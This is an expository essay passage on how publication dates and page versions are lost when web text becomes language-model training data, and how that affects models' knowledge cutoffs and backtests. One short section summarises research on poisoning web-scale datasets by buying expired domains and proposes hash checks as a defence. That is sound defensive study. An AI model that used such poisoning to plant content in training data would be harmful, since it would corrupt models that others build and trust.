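If f is 1%, then 100 of 10,000 authors foresaw the event, and by assumption their pages all still show the prediction. If e is also 1%, then 99 of the other 9,900 pages contain a similar passage for some other reason. That makes 199 pages with such a passage, of which 100 are genuine, so a reader who finds one has about a 50% chance of looking at real foresight. If a capture from before the event also contains the passage, and this cuts e to 0.01%, only about one false case remains among the 9,900, and the chance rises to about 99%.

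| Prior chance of foresight (f) | Result if e = 1% | Result if e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

The table shows that more surprising predictions need better evidence that they weren't added later. If hardly anyone could have foreseen an event, even a small chance of later editing outweighs the chance of real foresight. Readers may instead admire a prediction more because it was so unlikely.

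The value of e has to include every way the passage could be there without foresight, such as edits, false dates and lucky guesses. An early capture rules out later edits but not lucky guesses. For the account that posted 100 long shots, e is about 63% even if an archive captured every post on the day it appeared. If f is 1%, the surviving correct prediction raises the chance of real foresight only to 1.6%.

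The assumption that true predictions survive is optimistic because sites close and authors delete old posts. If only half of the true predictions were still online and e stayed at 1%, the 50% result would fall to 34%. Choosing a value for e is harder because no study reports one. It is also likely to be higher for pages that people cite as proof of foresight than for ordinary pages, since the cited pages attract attention because they fit what happened.

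In the Cummings case, the coronavirus passage can be ruled out as a prediction without any calculation, because captures of the page from shortly before 14 April 2020 lack it. The warning about laboratories was there before the pandemic, so it can't reflect hindsight about Covid-19. But a general warning has a fair chance of seeming right eventually, whoever makes it, so it deserves less credit than a prediction that named a virus and a year.

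### Hindsight without deceit

Editors can make an event look foreseeable without intending to mislead anyone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate what they knew beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Someone who updates an article after an event may select the facts that seem to lead up to it and leave out those that pointed elsewhere.

Wikipedia is a good place to look for this because its revision history is public. In *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge*, Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2018) compared versions of articles from before and after many kinds of events. They found hindsight bias only in the articles about disasters, and not in other categories such as elections.

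Most categories may have shown no bias because Wikipedia's rules limit contributions to verifiable information from reliable sources, or because those events might have produced little bias in anyone. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, tested the two explanations on a state election. The researchers surveyed one group of participants before and after the result, while other participants rated the Wikipedia article as it stood at each time. Wikipedia showed less hindsight bias than the individuals did. This supports the first explanation, though one election is a narrow basis for it.

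Disasters may differ from other events because people want them explained and investigators then publish explanations. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022) examined both possibilities, and the effect of content policies, in 40 real Wikipedia articles and three experiments in which participants wrote or edited articles. Changes made to an article after a disaster can also affect its readers. In an experiment, German and Vietnamese participants read the article on the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, either in the version from before the 2011 disaster or in one from eight weeks after it began. The results supported the theory that causal explanations are crucial to hindsight bias. Readers who learn how a disaster happened can easily come to feel that someone should have foreseen it.

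These studies are limited evidence about the wider web. They can only use articles that existed before the event, which excludes many subjects that had no article until something went wrong. Wikipedia also has sourcing rules and many editors who check one another, while a personal blog may have neither. The bias could be more common on blogs, but no comparable study has tested this.

An edit made after an event is also not necessarily biased. If an inquiry finds that managers ignored a warning, an accurate article should say so, even though the plant will then look more dangerous than it did before. But if the edited article carries an old date, even a fair account of the inquiry reveals the outcome too early.

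### Keeping revision honest

Publishers could stop changing pages after publication, which would keep the pages' dates accurate but also preserve their errors. Wired's original article suggested that Wright was probably Bitcoin's creator, and within days both Wired and Gizmodo published articles casting doubt on the idea. Someone who read only the original version from 8 December 2015 would come away believing a claim that Wired itself had begun to question. Uncorrected medical or safety advice could do much more harm.

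Publishers can correct a page and still leave a usable record. The simplest way is to put a dated note beside the changed passage, saying what is new. The New Statesman did part of this in its article on Cummings, adding a note at the top that the piece now includes Downing Street's confirmation of the edit. But the page also has an "updated" date of 21 September 2021, sixteen months after publication, with no explanation, so readers cannot tell whether anyone changed the wording that day.

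A public edit history solves that problem by showing each version. If a publisher doesn't provide one, an outside service sometimes does. News Sniffer, for example, shows versions of a news story about Wright's altered posts side by side. Such services monitor only some sites, and most readers never think to consult them.

For predictions, the safest practice is to leave the original text in place and date later comments separately. Striking through a mistaken forecast works better than replacing it, because readers can see what the author expected and later learned. Sometimes a publisher has good reason to remove the original, for instance when it names the wrong person in connection with a crime. The publisher can still add a dated note explaining that a passage was removed, and why, without repeating it.

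## How dates and versions are lost on the way into training data

Even if a publisher dates every change to a page, a developer can lose those dates while turning the page into training text. Suppose the museum's page about the bridge is longer than in the earlier example and has a fuller history. The museum published it in May 2017 and revised it in 2020. The local tourist board copied the page to its own site in 2021, and a crawler captured that copy in 2022. In July 2023, the museum silently added a 30-word sentence about the closure to its page, which was then 1,000 words long. The crawler captured the museum's page in February 2024.

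### From the crawl to the corpus

The crawler records the time of each capture, and some training corpora keep it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed nonsense to AI crawlers, traced one nonsense page into FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. The page's timestamp in FineWeb matched the Common Crawl capture time to the second. In such a corpus, the museum's page would be dated February 2024, when the crawler captured it, although most of its sentences are years older.

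Software then extracts the readable text and discards the page code. The datePublished and dateModified fields are in that code, so they are lost unless the developer saves them first. The visible line "last updated 2020" stays only if the software classifies it as part of the article.

A page's stated date is hard to extract reliably. htmldate's *Evaluation*, published by the program's own makers, compares six date-finding programs on 1,000 web pages. In the June 2026 run, accuracy ranged from 54% to 90%, with htmldate the most accurate. Most of the pages were in German, and the test left out pages whose date was unclear, so it doesn't show how accurate the programs are on the hardest cases.

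A wrong date can also look exact. If htmldate finds only a year but has to return a full date, it picks one in the middle of that year, according to htmldate's *Find the Publication Date of Web Pages*. The museum's "2020" would become a day in the summer of 2020. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) reports a similar problem with times of day. Of the 7,553 addresses in that study, 87.2% had a publication time, but 3,043 of those times were exactly midnight, which suggests that the source gave only a day.

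Some corpora put different kinds of date in one column. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI forecasters a searchable collection of old news, checks several places in the page code for a stated date and takes the first usable one. In the finished collection, 58.6% of the dates are publication dates, 28.3% are modification dates, and 13.1% are capture dates, used for pages with no usable stated date.

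Storing stated and capture dates separately makes some errors visible. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, rebuilt 281,620 missing records of news articles from web archives and stored both dates for each. In 8,062 records (2.9%), the capture came before the stated time of publication, so at least one of them must be wrong. Klimin suggests that the software misread the date or that the page had changed. The comparison can't catch the museum's silent edit, because a stated date of 2017 or 2020 is consistent with a capture in 2024.

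### Which copy survives

Developers commonly find near-duplicates by splitting each page into overlapping sequences of words and estimating how many sequences two pages share. *Forecast-Dojo* uses sequences of five words. The software turns each page's sequences into 128 numbers, arranged in eight groups of 16, and looks for pages on which a whole group agrees. Let s be the number of distinct sequences that both pages contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains. The chance of a match is then:

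1 − (1 − s¹⁶)⁸

The museum's page differs from the tourist board's copy by one 30-word sentence. If no sequence occurs twice on a page, the two share 992 of 1,030 sequences, so s is 0.963 and the chance of a match is 99.8%. If two versions instead had the same content but differed in 20 single words scattered through the text, such as renumbered footnotes, each changed word would break five sequences. Then s would fall to 0.82 and the chance of a match to 28%. With these settings, the software nearly always merges a page with its silently updated version, but often keeps both versions when they differ only in trivial details.

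When copies match, the developer's rule determines which one is kept. *Forecast-Dojo* keeps the copy with the earliest date. In this example, it would keep the museum's page, including the sentence from 2023, because of the page's old stated date. It would delete the tourist board's copy, which contains nothing later than 2021. As a second safeguard, *Forecast-Dojo* checks for articles whose content doesn't fit their date. The developers of Olmo 3 keep the most recently crawled copy, which would also be the museum's page. If the developer also discards the list of removed copies, nobody can tell from the corpus that an older version existed.

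### The version a model matches best

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how such processing affects finished models. They collected 85 versions of each of the 5,000 most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, one for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various language models predicted the first 512 tokens of each version.

Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For each model, they averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.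 The low point is sometimes broad, so they recommend reading it as a range of dates.

| Model | Wikipedia text in its training data | Version it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | Copy from March 2020, included three times, plus older web copies | March 2020 |
| Falcon (web-only version) | None from wikipedia.org, but copies on other sites in crawls up to February 2023 | About January 2020 |
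| RedPajama | Copy from March 2023, plus web copies from crawls between 2019 and 2023 | Mid-2019 |

The most striking result is for RedPajama, where the model best matches a version of Wikipedia almost four years older than the official copy in its training data. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of public training data for text resembling the same articles. They counted a document as a copy if its edit distance from one of the monthly versions was less than 20% of its length, and assigned it to the closest version. In the RedPajama data, over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023.

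The composition of the data makes this less surprising. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu et al., 2024) describes a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. The official March 2023 copy of Wikipedia supplies 24 billion of them, while five Common Crawl snapshots and C4, a cleaned corpus from a single crawl in April 2019, supply 1,053 billion. An article that appears once in the official copy can appear many times in the crawls.

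Cheng and colleagues identify two causes. One is that duplicate removal misses many duplicates. In the Falcon data they found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. C4's developers had tried to remove every repeated three-sentence passage, yet two copies of the article on Natalie Portman remained, with different spacing. RedPajama's Common Crawl data contained the article on Adam Sandler ten times. Its developers had removed duplicates from each snapshot separately, so the same article could also reappear in each new snapshot.

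The other cause is that new crawls contain a lot of old text. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016, probably because many sites copied articles and never updated them. Falcon's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but their data still contained the copies on other sites.

Comparing two versions of Pythia supports this account. The standard version, trained on three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, has a sharp low point in that month because the deliberate repetition outweighed the older copies from the web. Removing duplicates also removed the extra copies, and the model trained on the reduced data has a flatter curve with an earlier low point.

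Different models have their low points in different months on the same texts, so the cause can't simply be that some months' versions are easier to predict. The choice of articles is a more serious limit. The most frequently edited articles have unusually many versions, and the mismatch may be smaller for pages that are edited less often. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication, perplexity rose in early 2020, just when the models' web data ended.

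An old effective cutoff doesn't make a model safe for a backtest, because the cutoff describes the centre of a mixture of versions, and the newest version may be much later. The RedPajama model, for example, predicts the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best, but it also trained on all of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2023.

### Later measurements of cutoffs

The method in *Dated Data* requires a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Newer studies instead test models with questions about dated events. This measures how recent a model's knowledge of events is, which is related to its effective cutoff, but it doesn't show which version of a page the model learned from.

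*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the events in them were reported. It scores each answer from 0 to 2 and uses a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's average score changed. xAI declared a cutoff of November 2024 for Grok-4, and the model's average score dropped in that month. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered November 2023. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although the declared cutoff was in mid-2024.

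Some models' scores dropped twice. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text. But scores for models from Google, Mistral and Moonshot also dropped for events from the second half of February 2023 onward, and four companies are unlikely to have ended their main data in the same fortnight. The later questions may have been harder, or the companies may have relied on similar web data. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused to answer 47% of the questions from the middle period, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

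In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them from 2026, on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts. There were 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's scores by month that starts high, declines and levels off, and took the first month of the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. Four older models scored roughly at chance on the same questions, which helps to rule out that the later questions were simply harder.

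| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Measured boundary | Range in repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

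Both OpenAI models seem to know facts from after their declared cutoffs, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears in the table. A model whose data ended on 30 April should reach the low level in May, so GPT-6-Astra reaches it only a month later than expected. The range for GPT-5.6-Sol includes March, the month expected from its declared cutoff. Li and colleagues also note that some facts may have circulated before the month they assigned them to.

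The boundary found for Claude-Haiku-4.5 agrees with the date up to which Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable, but Anthropic also says that the training data runs to July 2025. A backtest starting in March 2025 would therefore overlap with the training data. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date instead, since the model can't have trained on anything later. This works only if the developer doesn't change the model after release, which outsiders can check for downloadable models but not for those that run on a company's servers.

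### Three ways to cut a corpus at a date

Developers who want a corpus that ends at a chosen date have to decide whether to test the stated date, the capture date of their copy, or the date any archive first captured the same text. Suppose the cutoff is the end of 2020 and the corpus contains four passages about the bridge.

| Passage and year of writing | Available dates | Cut by stated date | Cut by capture date | Cut by earliest matching capture |
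|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum's sentence on the closure, 2023 | Stated 2017 and 2020; captured 2024 | Keeps it (wrong) | Removes it | Removes it |
| Museum's opening paragraph, 2017 | Stated 2017 and 2020; captured 2024; an archive has the paragraph from 2018 | Keeps it | Removes it (wrong) | Keeps it |
| Newspaper report on the cracks, 2019 | Stated 2019; first captured 2022 | Keeps it | Removes it (wrong) | Removes it (wrong) |
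| Engineer's blog post, 2016 | Stated 2022, after site software renewed the date; captured 2019 | Removes it (wrong) | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Filtering pages by their stated date takes little work and keeps a lot of old text, but it also keeps every silent edit to a page with an old date. For example, it would keep the page El Lahib and colleagues found that mentions Finland's entry into NATO. Requiring both the publication date and the modification date to be early enough helps only when the publisher keeps the modification date accurate.

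Cutting by capture date excludes all text written after the cutoff, provided that the capture times are right. It also excludes every older page that the crawler first reached after the cutoff. This loss is worst for early cutoffs, because a page from 2005 may not appear in any crawl until years later. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses this kind of cut to train a series of models with yearly cutoffs.

Some of those pages can be recovered by matching text to its earliest capture, as Jatowt and colleagues do for the parts of a page, but only if an archive has them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked up the addresses in C4 at the Internet Archive and found only about 65% of them. The archive had indexed some of these pages many months after they were created, so a cut based on capture dates would still remove some text that is old.

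*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* matched page addresses against a web archive, which was enough to estimate the age of a whole corpus. To exclude text written after a certain date, a developer has to match the text itself. If the cutoff were the end of 2019, a filter that matched only addresses would accept the passage that Dominic Cummings added to his blog post in April 2020, because the archive already had an earlier copy of the page.

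The developer must also decide how close a match has to be. If the software accepts differences of up to 20%, the threshold Cheng and colleagues used when they counted Wikipedia versions, it will match the museum's current page to a capture from 2020 and let the sentence about the closure through. If it requires identical paragraphs, it will exclude a paragraph from 2017 because a comma was corrected in 2023. The developer can avoid this problem by training on the archived copy instead of using it to approve the current page. The corpus then contains the page as it stood in 2018, including errors that the museum has since corrected.

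For a test of foresight, selecting pages by capture date is the safest starting point, because one leaked outcome can do more harm than many missing pages. A historian of language who wants a large sample of writing from 2015 might reasonably use stated dates and accept some later edits.

### Datasets that contain only addresses

Because of storage, privacy or copyright concerns, some dataset maintainers publish only a list of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the content. Two people who use the same list in different years can therefore train on different material while citing the same dataset.

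*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines the security risk of distributing a dataset as a list of web addresses. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name controls what later users download from its addresses. Even when nobody has bad intentions, the content is then newer than the age of the list suggests.

Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each file along with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and with a method such as SHA-256, any change to the file changes the hash. Users compute the hash of each file they download and discard the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study now publish these hashes.

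The check also rejects files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, downloaded in 2018. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Website owners often compress, crop or resize images, so many of the other 1.8 million probably showed much the same picture. A user who applied the check strictly would have kept a third of the dataset. The loss could be greater for web pages, because a new menu or advertisement changes the hash of the whole page.

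No one can recover the earlier file from its hash, so someone still has to keep a copy. The hash also doesn't show when the file existed, unless the maintainer establishes when the hash was made, for example with a public timestamp.

### What to record for each document

A few fields per document would preserve most of the evidence that developers now lose.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full address | Finding other captures of the page |
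| Capture time | Setting the latest possible date of writing |
| Stated publication and modification dates, in separate fields | Keeping the publisher's claims apart from the capture time |
| Source and precision of each stated date | Recognising padded or guessed dates |
| Hash of the original page and hash of the extracted text | Telling a changed article from a changed menu |
| Location of the capture in its archive | Letting others read the original page |
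| Links to earlier captures and removed duplicates | Finding out which passages are new |

These fields take up little space. Two SHA-256 hashes per document take up 64 bytes, which would add up to about 630 gigabytes for the 9.8 billion documents that remained after the Olmo 3 developers removed duplicates. By comparison, the second version of RedPajama takes up 270 terabytes. Links between versions take more work to add, because the developer has to compare pages across many crawls.

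For each rebuilt news record, Klimin stores the address, capture time, publication time, how precise the date is, and how it was determined. For pages from Common Crawl, it also stores the archive file and the page's position in it. The published description mentions hashes only for the dataset's own files and doesn't mention links between versions of an article.

Large training corpora usually keep less, but researchers can recover some of what they drop. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine families of open corpora derived from Common Crawl, including C4, RedPajama and FineWeb. If a corpus records each document's URL and the crawl it came from, a researcher can look up the capture time and original HTML in Common Crawl. This doesn't always work, because Common Crawl has removed New York Times articles from recent releases over copyright concerns.

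In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a corpus to test whether developers could update a language model month by month instead of retraining it from scratch. They divided 114 Common Crawl releases, from May 2013 to July 2024, into monthly training sets totaling 2.9 trillion tokens. They prepared each month's data without using anything from later months, so they left out a popular quality filter trained on data from all periods.

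They also removed duplicates only within each month, explaining that doing so across months might delete updated pages on which a few key facts had changed. The museum's page could therefore appear in the 2018 set without the closure and in the 2024 set with it. This approach leaves a lot of repeated text across the sets. They dated each set by the month of the crawl release, so old pages still appear in recent sets, as they do whenever data is divided by capture date.

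In the experiments, models trained on a mixture of new and old months of data performed nearly as well as models retrained every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Old data improved predictions about mathematics and the stable programming library NumPy, but could make them worse for PyTorch, a library whose documentation changes quickly.

To test the models on changing facts, the TiC-LM researchers also needed monthly copies of Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation keeps only the four most recent months, so the researchers took older copies from the Internet Archive, where several months are missing. Anyone can rebuild a missing month of Wikipedia from its public revision history, but the researchers knew of no comparable full history for Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts.

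## What mixed-up dates do to a model's sense of history

Developers train a language model to predict each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model rates similar text as more probable. The date of writing affects this calculation only if it appears in the text. If extraction removes the museum's line "last updated 2020", the model receives the 2017 sentence about the bridge's two lanes and the 2023 sentence about its closure without dates.

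Developers usually shuffle the documents too, so their order doesn't indicate when they were written. If a corpus contains four old copies of a page that describe the bridge as open and one new copy that describes it as closed, a model that matched those proportions would give "open" a probability of 80%. Such repetition also helps explain why effective cutoffs can be so old.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that document length, grammar and topics in three web corpora shift steadily over time, so a model could still, in principle, learn to estimate roughly how old a text is. That would hardly help with a silent edit, since the text around the new sentence is old. The order in which a text mentions events is also only a weak guide to the order in which they happened, according to *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023).

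### Three abilities

A sense of history involves at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordering events | Did engineers find the cracks before or after the town closed the bridge? |
| Dating facts | Was the bridge open in 2022? |
| Reconstructing expectations | In 2022, which part of the bridge did people expect to fail first? |

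The museum's silent edit does little to confuse a model about the order of events, because the new sentence dates the closure to June 2023. A vaguer edit, such as "the bridge is closed" on a page dated 2017, could mislead a model about when the bridge was open. But other pages would probably contradict it, and people can keep writing accurate accounts of 2022 for as long as records survive.

Edited pages most directly threaten a model's ability to reconstruct what people expected in the past. The best evidence of what people expected in 2022 is what they had written by then. Most subjects have little such evidence, so one undated sentence, such as the museum's forecast that the east pier would fail first, could be a large share of what a model takes as evidence, even if an editor wrote it after the closure.

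### Putting events in order

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested whether models could put events in chronological order. They first asked for the year of each event and discarded any that a model got wrong, so later mistakes could not come from not knowing the dates. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shuffled lists of 20th-century events, with 20 trials for each list length.

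| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order | Average rank correlation (1 = perfect order) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.79 |

GPT-4.1 got the broad sequence right but could not produce a long list without mistakes. When it sorted lists of US presidents, it also left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials and added presidents who weren't on the list in 64.

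Models that work through a problem before answering did far better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking perfectly sorted lists of presidents of every length up to 43, as did GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as GPT-4.1.

In a harder task, the models had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. GPT-4.1 never picked the right set in 100 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed it twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort succeeded every time.

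The last task was to spot anachronisms. GPT-4.1 was right more than 90% of the time about whether a president could have used a particular invention in office, though it wrongly answered that George W. Bush could have used generative AI. Its accuracy fell to about 80% in some batches of questions about whether three presidents had all been alive at once.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the best of them already had perfect scores on sorting. Mixed-up dates are therefore unlikely to do most of their damage to a model's ordering of well-known events. Many pages give the years of presidencies, and a model that can reason at enough length can recall those years and compare them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman were interested in a harder problem, which arises because financial researchers often tell a model to use only information from before a certain date. That instruction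 assumes that the model can tell which information that is.

### Knowing which fact held when

Walat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* that models often miss or ignore the period a question asks about. This may be partly because of how developers mix their training data.

In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They gave the data to one model in random order and to the other year by year, saving a version of the second model after each year's data.

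They tested both with questions such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. The questions came from 7,167 entries in Wikidata, nearly all with answers that had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. In the multiple-choice version, many of the wrong options were correct answers for other years, so a model could not answer correctly just by recognising someone who had once coached the team.

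The two models performed equally well on general tests of language and knowledge but differed on dated facts. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on 2024, although its data ran to that year. The final ordered model scored 34.1% on 2018, 32.4% on 2020 and 38.6% on 2024, compared with about 25% for guessing. The openly available models Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 also did worse on questions about more recent years. Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favours older facts because successive crawls repeat them.

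The comparison is flawed because the shuffled data covers 2020 to 2024 and the ordered data covers 2018 to 2025. The final ordered model therefore also trained on a year of pages looking back on 2024. That extra year can't fully explain the result, because earlier versions of the model, whose data ended sooner, also did best on the year just before their data ended.

Ordered training also makes the model lose some older knowledge as it learns newer facts. When the researchers mixed pages from 2020 into the last stage of training, the model recovered a little of that knowledge but did worse on facts from 2021 to 2025.

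A model may favour recent facts without connecting each fact with its year. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested this with invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs, universities and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Even when each record began with a phrase such as "In 2010", small models trained on the records in chronological order answered well about the latest period but poorly about earlier years. Models trained on the same records in random order did well on all the years tested.

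Zhao and Zhu explain this by calculating how much the year helps to predict a fact. Let I be the person and the attribute in question, V its value and Y the year. The benefit of the year is then:

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | I)

The loss is higher when the model gives the correct value a lower probability. The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much Y reveals about V when I is already known. Suppose someone worked for one company for 12 years and another for the next 12. In shuffled data with one record per year, a model that ignores the year does best by giving each company a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit per record. A model that uses the year can reduce the loss to zero. In ordered data, a long run of records names the same company, so the model can predict the company without using the year, and learning how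 the company depends on the year would barely reduce the loss.

This suggests that a model learns when facts were true if it sees different versions of them close together, with correct dates. Web pages are rarely dated this clearly.

### Asking a model to ignore the future

Researchers can test how well a model reconstructs past expectations by giving it an earlier cutoff date in the prompt and telling it to disregard anything later. If this worked, anyone could backtest a current model without worrying about what it had learned since that date.

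In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with three sets of questions. In the first, they asked directly about facts that had changed, such as who was president. In the second, they asked for definitions of words that had gained new meanings, such as "TikTok". In the third, they asked about plans that a later event had disrupted. For example, with a cutoff of 2018, the model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the Covid-19 pandemic had not yet delayed them until 2021.

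Across three models, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70% of the definitions, but only 19.2% of the questions about disrupted plans. The plan questions come closest to testing past expectations, though they have only two possible answers, and Gao and colleagues counted any change of answer after the instruction as a success.

Forecasts are a more sensitive measure, because a model can use what it has learned without stating it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcome came before every model's training cutoff for 201 of the questions and after every cutoff for the other 276. The researchers told every model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than all the outcomes. If the instruction worked, a model would be about equally accurate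 on both groups.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores, but the models remained more accurate on outcomes from before their cutoffs. Six ordinary models still scored better on these older questions by an average of 0.064, and three reasoning models by 0.086. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, leaving gaps of 0.067 and 0.097, respectively.

Li and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the newer questions were simply harder. People forecasting on Metaculus had almost the same Brier scores on the older questions (0.232) and the newer ones (0.243). The researchers also compared two models on questions about the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, though the two were about equally accurate on events after both cutoffs.

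Reading a model's reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem. An automated check found no reference to later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations, yet these models had the larger gaps. The leak was sometimes obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100%, and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' approval.

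How much models benefit from remembered outcomes depends on the questions. The instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive far more coverage. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on questions from the betting site Polymarket without that instruction. Their average scores before and after the cutoff differed by only about 0.03, with slightly worse scores on the older questions.

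Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their assigned cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. On questions about disrupted plans, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. An ordinary request to think step by step lowered it to 25.1%, possibly because the model brought up facts from after the cutoff as it reasoned. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff.

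The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on about 70% of the disrupted plans, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. The evidence may conflict because the tasks differ. A model can work out the original date of the Olympics from the four-year cycle, even if it knows about the delay, but it has no such rule for working out how likely an election result seemed two years earlier.

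### Why an instruction doesn't remove knowledge

An instruction to ignore events after a cutoff date doesn't change the model's parameters. The model still has everything it learned from later text, and the instruction can only change how that knowledge affects the answer. Later knowledge is easiest to exclude when the question concerns a single fact with a well-known date. For example, the model can recall that the Olympics took place in 2021, compare that with a cutoff of 2018 and leave it out.

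Much of what a model learns consists of associations between words rather than dated facts. Suppose that many reports from after June 2023 use words such as "shifted" and "failure" about the bridge's east pier. Training on them makes "east pier" a more likely answer to any question about the bridge's weak points. If a user tells the model to use a 2020 knowledge cutoff, it may avoid mentioning the closure and still name the east pier. Gao and colleagues suggest that missing timestamps in the training text may be one reason such instructions fail.

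A model that followed instructions perfectly and ignored every page with a stated date after 2020 would still use silently edited text, such as the museum's sentence about the east pier.

### Attaching dates to the training text

Developers could instead give the model dates while it learns. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), Dhingra and colleagues put the time of writing in front of each training text. This improved the models' memory for facts that change over time and made the models easier to update. The updated models matched ones retrained from scratch while using one-thirtieth of the training steps, and they kept what they had learned from older data. Without dates, training on new text alone tends to overwrite old facts, because nothing marks them as coming from a different period.

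The newer experiments by Zhao and Zhu show that putting a date in front of the text is not enough to make a model use the date if the model can predict the text without it. Their models trained in chronological order barely used the year, though they learned new facts in 27% to 58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled text. The models had at most 682 million parameters, and every date in the invented biographies was correct.

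In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) divide the training text into periods and train a separate model on each. When a question comes with a date, the system uses only the models for that period and earlier ones. This goes further than an instruction, because the parameters trained on later periods don't affect the answer.

All these methods depend on the dates that developers supply. If a developer labels the museum's page with its stated date of 2017, the model learns that someone in 2017 predicted the east pier's failure. That label is worse than no label because it ties the hindsight firmly to the wrong year. A system with a separate model for each period would train its 2017 model on the sentence, and that model's answers about 2017 would draw on it.

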